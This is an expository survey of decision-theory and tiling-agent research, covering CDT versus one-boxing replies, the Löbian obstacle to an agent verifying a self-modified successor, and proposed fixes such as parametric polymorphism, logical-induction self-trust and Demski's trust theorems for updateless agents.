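Causal decision theorists can accept all these calculations and deny that they count against CDT. Suppose a predictor pays a million dollars to anyone who chooses options in alphabetical order. An agent that maximises expected value would rewrite itself to choose alphabetically, but nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is the rational way to make decisions. Gibbard and Harper made the same reply about Newcomb's problem in 1978, arguing that irrational people will get rich if a predictor rewards irrationality.

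James Joyce developed the reply in 1999 with two characters. Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and gets nothing else, while Irene refuses it and gets the million. Joyce thinks Rachel can admit she would like to be the type of person who refuses. She wishes she had Irene's options, because Irene had a million dollars available and Rachel did not. But she can still think Irene made a mistake by leaving $1,000 behind.

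Defenders of one-boxing answer that the alphabetical predictor rewards an agent for how it chooses, while Newcomb's predictor rewards it only for what it chooses. Newcomb's predictor would give the million even to an agent that took one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet. Rachel's type consists only of the choice she is going to make, so it is unlike a gene that the predictor happens to dislike.

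This answer depends on which problems count as fair. A causal theorist can insist that only action-determined problems are fair, and on those CDT does best and never recommends its own replacement. Each side then has a standard of fairness that favours its own theory, so appealing to fairness can't settle the dispute.

A causal theorist can also deny that CDT's recommendations conflict, because they concern acts with different effects. Installing a one-boxing successor at noon causes the predictor to fill the box at 1 p.m., whereas taking one box in the evening has no effect on what the box contains. Soares and Fallenstein object that the agent has the same preferences throughout, yet would pay at noon to stop itself from following CDT in the evening. An agent that acts as it would have committed itself to act doesn't need to pay or to be warned in advance.

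Schwarz points out that the case for FDT assumes we should judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. If we accept this premise, CDT's recommendation to install a one-boxing program is strong evidence against two-boxing. Otherwise, it shows only that such a program would be profitable to have. Joyce denies the premise for a person choosing a single act.

An agent's refusal to change itself is not good evidence that it is rational. An agent that always picks the alphabetically first option will choose "keep" over "rewrite" when offered the chance to change its code. Another agent might value its present way of thinking so highly that no reward could persuade it to change. Both would remain stable under self-modification, even if they always took $5 when they could have taken $10.

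## Whether the agent can verify its rewritten successor

Suppose an agent has found a better decision procedure and has a program meant to carry it out. Before handing over control, the agent must establish that the program shares its goals, reaches reliable conclusions, and will still choose well after learning its own action. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent and its successor each have power over the other, because the agent decides exactly what the successor will be, but the successor may be far more intelligent once it runs.

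### Trusting without predicting

An agent can verify a simple successor, such as a program that always takes the $10 bill, by working out what it would do in every situation. But an agent usually wants a successor that can do things the agent can't, and it can't predict everything such a successor would do. If a weak chess player could predict every move of a strong program, she could play those moves and would no longer be weak. In a 2013 draft on self-modifying agents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore proposed the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which requires a theory of trust to work even when the agent can't predict its successor's actions. The agent has to reason from general facts about the successor, such as the rule it uses to accept actions.

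Successful prediction would also bring back the original problem, because the successor is the agent's own later self.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, which includes PA, and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. Its proposed successor follows the same rule but searches for proofs faster. The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b is safe.
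2. So if the successor takes b, T proves that b is safe.
3. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
4. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can derive the first two steps from the successor's code. It doesn't know which actions the successor will take, so it needs step 3 for every possible action b. But by Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 for a particular b only if T also proves that b is safe. If T proved step 3 for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including those it can prove dangerous, and would therefore be inconsistent.

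The agent could instead prove each action safe in advance, but then it would be doing the successor's work. The obstacle applies even if the successor is an exact copy. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't affirm that the reasoning it used before the modification was sound. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such reasoners modest because they trust the particular beliefs they can prove but not their beliefs in general.

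A limit on proof length doesn't remove the obstacle. In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considers sentences p(k) that depend on a number k. Suppose a system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true, where f grows fast enough. The system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Critch's main example is a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, both find a proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough, although it may seem that each would wait for the other until its search ran out. Critch reports seeing dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked about this, and without hints, all of them got it wrong at first.

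### A chain of weaker successors

An agent can get past the obstacle by using a stronger system than its successor. Let PA₁ be PA together with axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true. Let PA₂ add the same kind of axioms about PA₁, and let PA₃ add them about PA₂. An agent that uses PA₃ can then start this chain:

| Generation | Its system | Strongest system in the chain it can approve for a successor |
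|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA₃ | PA₂ |
| 2 | PA₂ | PA₁ |
| 3 | PA₁ | PA |
| 4 | PA | None; the successor would need a system weaker than PA |

Each rewrite uses up one layer of trust, even if it only makes the program run faster. A designer could start with a thousand layers, but every generation would still be able to prove less than the one before it.

Researchers therefore look for properties that "tile", meaning that an agent with those properties has no reason to change them and so passes them on to the next generation. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two constructions from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft that produce endless sequences of agents. Each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a level of deductive strength chosen at the start.

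The best-known method of this kind, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same formal system, which mentions an unspecified whole number κ. Roughly, if κ is above zero, an agent may accept any statement its successor proves, once κ in that statement is replaced with κ − 1. A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* suggested that some later agent would discover that κ was too small, which would end the chain. The reply was that no agent ever discovers anything about κ, so these agents can always approve one another and can prove this.

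The same discussion places satisficers first among the agents that can provably tile, followed by meliorizers, and does not include maximisers. A meliorizer can still take the $5 because of a spurious proof, so tiling doesn't ensure good choices.

### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* tries a different change. A program must accept chocolate when offered and decide which programs to accept as successors. A program is good if every program in every chain of successors that starts with it accepts the chocolate. The program accepts a successor only after proving in T that the successor is good.

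This program can't accept itself. To do so, it would have to prove that if T proves any program good, that program really is good. This would have to hold even for a bot that refuses chocolate. T can prove that this bot isn't good, so it would follow that T never proves the bot good, and therefore that T never proves a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, T could prove this only if it were inconsistent.

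The repair redefines a program as "good" if it accepts chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, T *proves* that the successor is good in the same sense. To accept itself, the program has to show that whenever it has a proof that a successor is good, such a proof exists. That is trivially true, so the program accepts itself. It also accepts the original version.

However, T itself can't prove that every later program accepts chocolate. It can prove only that a proof of this will exist at each stage, and an outside observer has to trust those proofs. The repair is also brittle. The new program rejects a harmless program that looks for a proof that a proof exists, because T can't infer that a proof exists from the existence of a proof that one exists. The author admits that the idea is old and depends on adding a layer of provability in exactly the right place.

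### Restricting or weakening the reasoning

The agent could also let its successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency* observes that the agent then only has to judge whether a particular conclusion justifies a particular action, which is easier than giving general permission to act. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean protecting some of the code from rewriting. But if the protected code is the part that compares actions, any fault in those comparisons will survive every upgrade.

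*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic of knowledge and belief instead. Its agents know only truths, never believe inconsistencies and have strong evidence for their beliefs, but they don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in the resulting logic. The authors consider this a better model of human-like agents, who have imperfect information about their surroundings. The logic is less useful for a program whose "knowledge" consists of what PA proves, because provability in PA meets Löb's conditions whatever logic the designer uses to describe it.

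### Self-trust in logical induction

An agent may not need to be certain that its successor is safe. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* suggested accepting a small chance of failure at each step, as long as the chances shrink fast enough to keep the whole chain almost certainly safe. For example, if the chance of failure is 1% in the first generation and halves with each generation after that, the total chance can't exceed 2%, however long the chain is. The post's author replied that the agent would still need a reason to trust its probabilities.

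Logical inductors offer a partial reason. As the author describes the result, if an inductor supposes that its later self will give a claim probability p, its own probability for the claim approaches p. For example, if it learned that its later self would be 80% sure that a rewrite was safe, it would become about 80% sure now. It can therefore defer to a more informed version of itself without predicting how that version will reach its conclusions.

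This guarantee holds only in the long run. Unfounded beliefs can affect an inductor for a long time, provided their total effect is finite. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport add in *Understanding Trust* that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. That is a serious problem for UDT, which depends on a prior.

Another difficulty is that an agent can't assign a probability to a full description of its own state of belief, which is the relevant "observation" while it is still thinking. At any given time, an inductor assigns probabilities to finitely many sentences, and a sentence describing all those probabilities would be far too long to be one of them. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction addresses this by adding rules for beliefs about such long sentences, but other problems remain. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's 2024 call for help with this research, mentions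 Eisenstat's limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction. Demski hoped to improve that result significantly.

Self-trust also concerns only a successor's beliefs, not how it acts on them. An inductor can correctly expect its later self to have accurate beliefs even if that later self takes the $5 every day.

### The 2025 theorems for updateless agents

*Understanding Trust* deals with actions. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second given the chance.

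The simplest theorem covers the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once, and it assumes that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. Suppose a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron. It could instead follow a policy of pretending to solder and then behaving exactly as the rewired robot would. Both policies have the same payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers the rewiring. But this agent chooses all its responses in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision, so the theorem does not establish the Vingean principle.

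Dai's earlier version of UDT, which chooses each response separately, can have a good reason to rewrite itself. In another example from the paper, an agent twice chooses between a red and a green button, and its memory of the first choice is erased. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that on the second occasion it is 80% confident that it chose red the first time. Red then has an expected payoff of $4 and green $2, so it chooses red. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself to choose whole policies.

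The strongest theorem excludes these coordination failures. It also assumes that each rewrite changes only one response, can't force further rewrites, and has the same value as behaving that way without the rewrite. The agent must be certain that it will take whichever action its calculation ranks highest, but it need not know which action that is. It must also expect this choice to be at least as valuable as the best action it could name now. Under these conditions, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, although it might do so if the options were tied.

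Demski and his coauthors consider the last condition too strong, and compare meeting it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Suppose the agent choosing between the two bills can rewrite itself at noon so that it will take the $10 this evening. It values each bill correctly, but is only 60% confident that its evening calculation will favour the $10. Leaving itself unchanged is worth 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $5 = $8, and rewriting itself is worth $10, so it prefers the rewrite. To meet the condition, it would have to be certain that it will take the $10. But then taking the $5 has probability 0, so the value of taking it is undefined.

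*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned draft that builds on this theorem, lets the agent fall short of the condition by an amount ε, in which case it expects to gain at most ε from a rewrite. In the example above, an agent that is 99% confident of taking the $10 values leaving its choice open at $9.95, so it would gain only five cents by committing itself in advance. The draft argues that this shortfall approaches zero on average if the agent learns from repeated decisions. Its proofs need independent checking.

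Demski's 2025 paper *Communication & Trust* relaxes the assumption that a rewrite always succeeds. According to *Understanding trust project update*, it gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which Demski considers an incremental improvement. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, his current project uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, to study when one should trust the other.

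### Choosing well after learning the action

None of these results shows that a successor will choose well after it learns its own action. The proof-based results are about whether the successor's proofs are reliable, and a spurious proof is reliable in this sense. Even an agent that could fully trust its successor's proofs could not be sure that the successor would take the $10. In the chocolate example, the programmer writes the right answer into the code, so the program never has to compare two actions.

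The theorems for UDT don't cover an agent that already knows its own action. They value each action by conditioning on the agent's taking it, which *Understanding Trust* justifies by assuming that the agent doesn't already know the details of its own policy. The agent knows that it will take the action its calculation ranks highest, so if it finishes the calculation, it knows its action. The other actions can then have probability 0, and the theorems don't define how to value them in that case.

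The unsigned draft comes closer. One of its lemmas, used in the argument for self-trust, avoids division by zero by never using the probabilities that would be undefined for actions the agent is certain not to take. But the lemma assumes that the agent has already chosen an action at least as good as any alternative, whatever the agent's other response turns out to be. Without that assumption, the draft requires the agent to keep exploring every combination of actions, at a rate that falls towards zero, so in some rounds it must do something other than what it would normally do. The agent then does nearly as well as possible on average, but only over many repetitions of a stable problem.

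Demski faces the same difficulty in planning his next theorem. In *Coherent Care*, he argues that a fair test of a decision theory should give the agent accurate beliefs about its situation. One way to make this precise assigns probability 0 to every action the agent won't choose, so EDT can't evaluate those actions. He thinks several remedies are possible but doesn't commit to one.

Testing offers a different kind of evidence. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an AI system that keeps its underlying model fixed and changes only a small adapter and the software around the model. It accepts only changes that pass a statistical test with a fixed limit on errors. In a similar test, a designer could tell a successor that it will take the $5, then see which bill it takes. If the successor did well in many such tests, the designer would have reason to trust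 it in similar cases, but wouldn't know what it would do after finding a proof that never came up in testing. The paper's method can also only select among behaviours that the fixed model already produces.

### Proofs about a successor that uses the chicken rule

A successor can protect itself from spurious proofs with the chicken rule, but this makes its choices harder to verify. Suppose the successor uses the halting-oracle version of the rule with a sound system S. S can't prove that the successor rejects a bill, because the successor would then take that bill and the proof's conclusion would be false. S also can't prove that the successor takes the $10, even though it does, because S could then prove that it rejects the $5. The first agent can prove in S that the successor takes the $10 if S is sound. To drop that condition, it needs a stronger system than its successor's, so each successor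 in a chain must again use a weaker system than the one before.

If the successor checks only proofs up to a certain length, S can prove which bill the successor takes, but the first agent would have to search further than its successor to find the proof. That is unrealistic if the successor is more capable.

A first agent with a stronger system could find the proof, but giving the proof to the successor would create another problem. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers an agent that sees a proof of its own action. The agent is open to spurious proofs if it goes along with the proof, and it faces problems like Troll Bridge if it is willing to defy it. If the successor adds "I take the $10" to its axioms and applies the chicken rule to the new system, it can prove that it doesn't take the $5, so it takes the $5. The first agent's proof was about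 a successor that had not added this axiom.

A successor that values each bill by intervention is easier to verify because it doesn't need the chicken rule. The first agent can check from the code that the successor ignores predictions of its own action when it compares the bills. If the successor's causal graph is right about what each bill pays, the first agent can prove that the successor takes the $10 whatever forecast it receives. But such a proof assumes the graph is correct, and in a more complex world a more capable successor would probably have to learn its graph after the first agent had handed over control.
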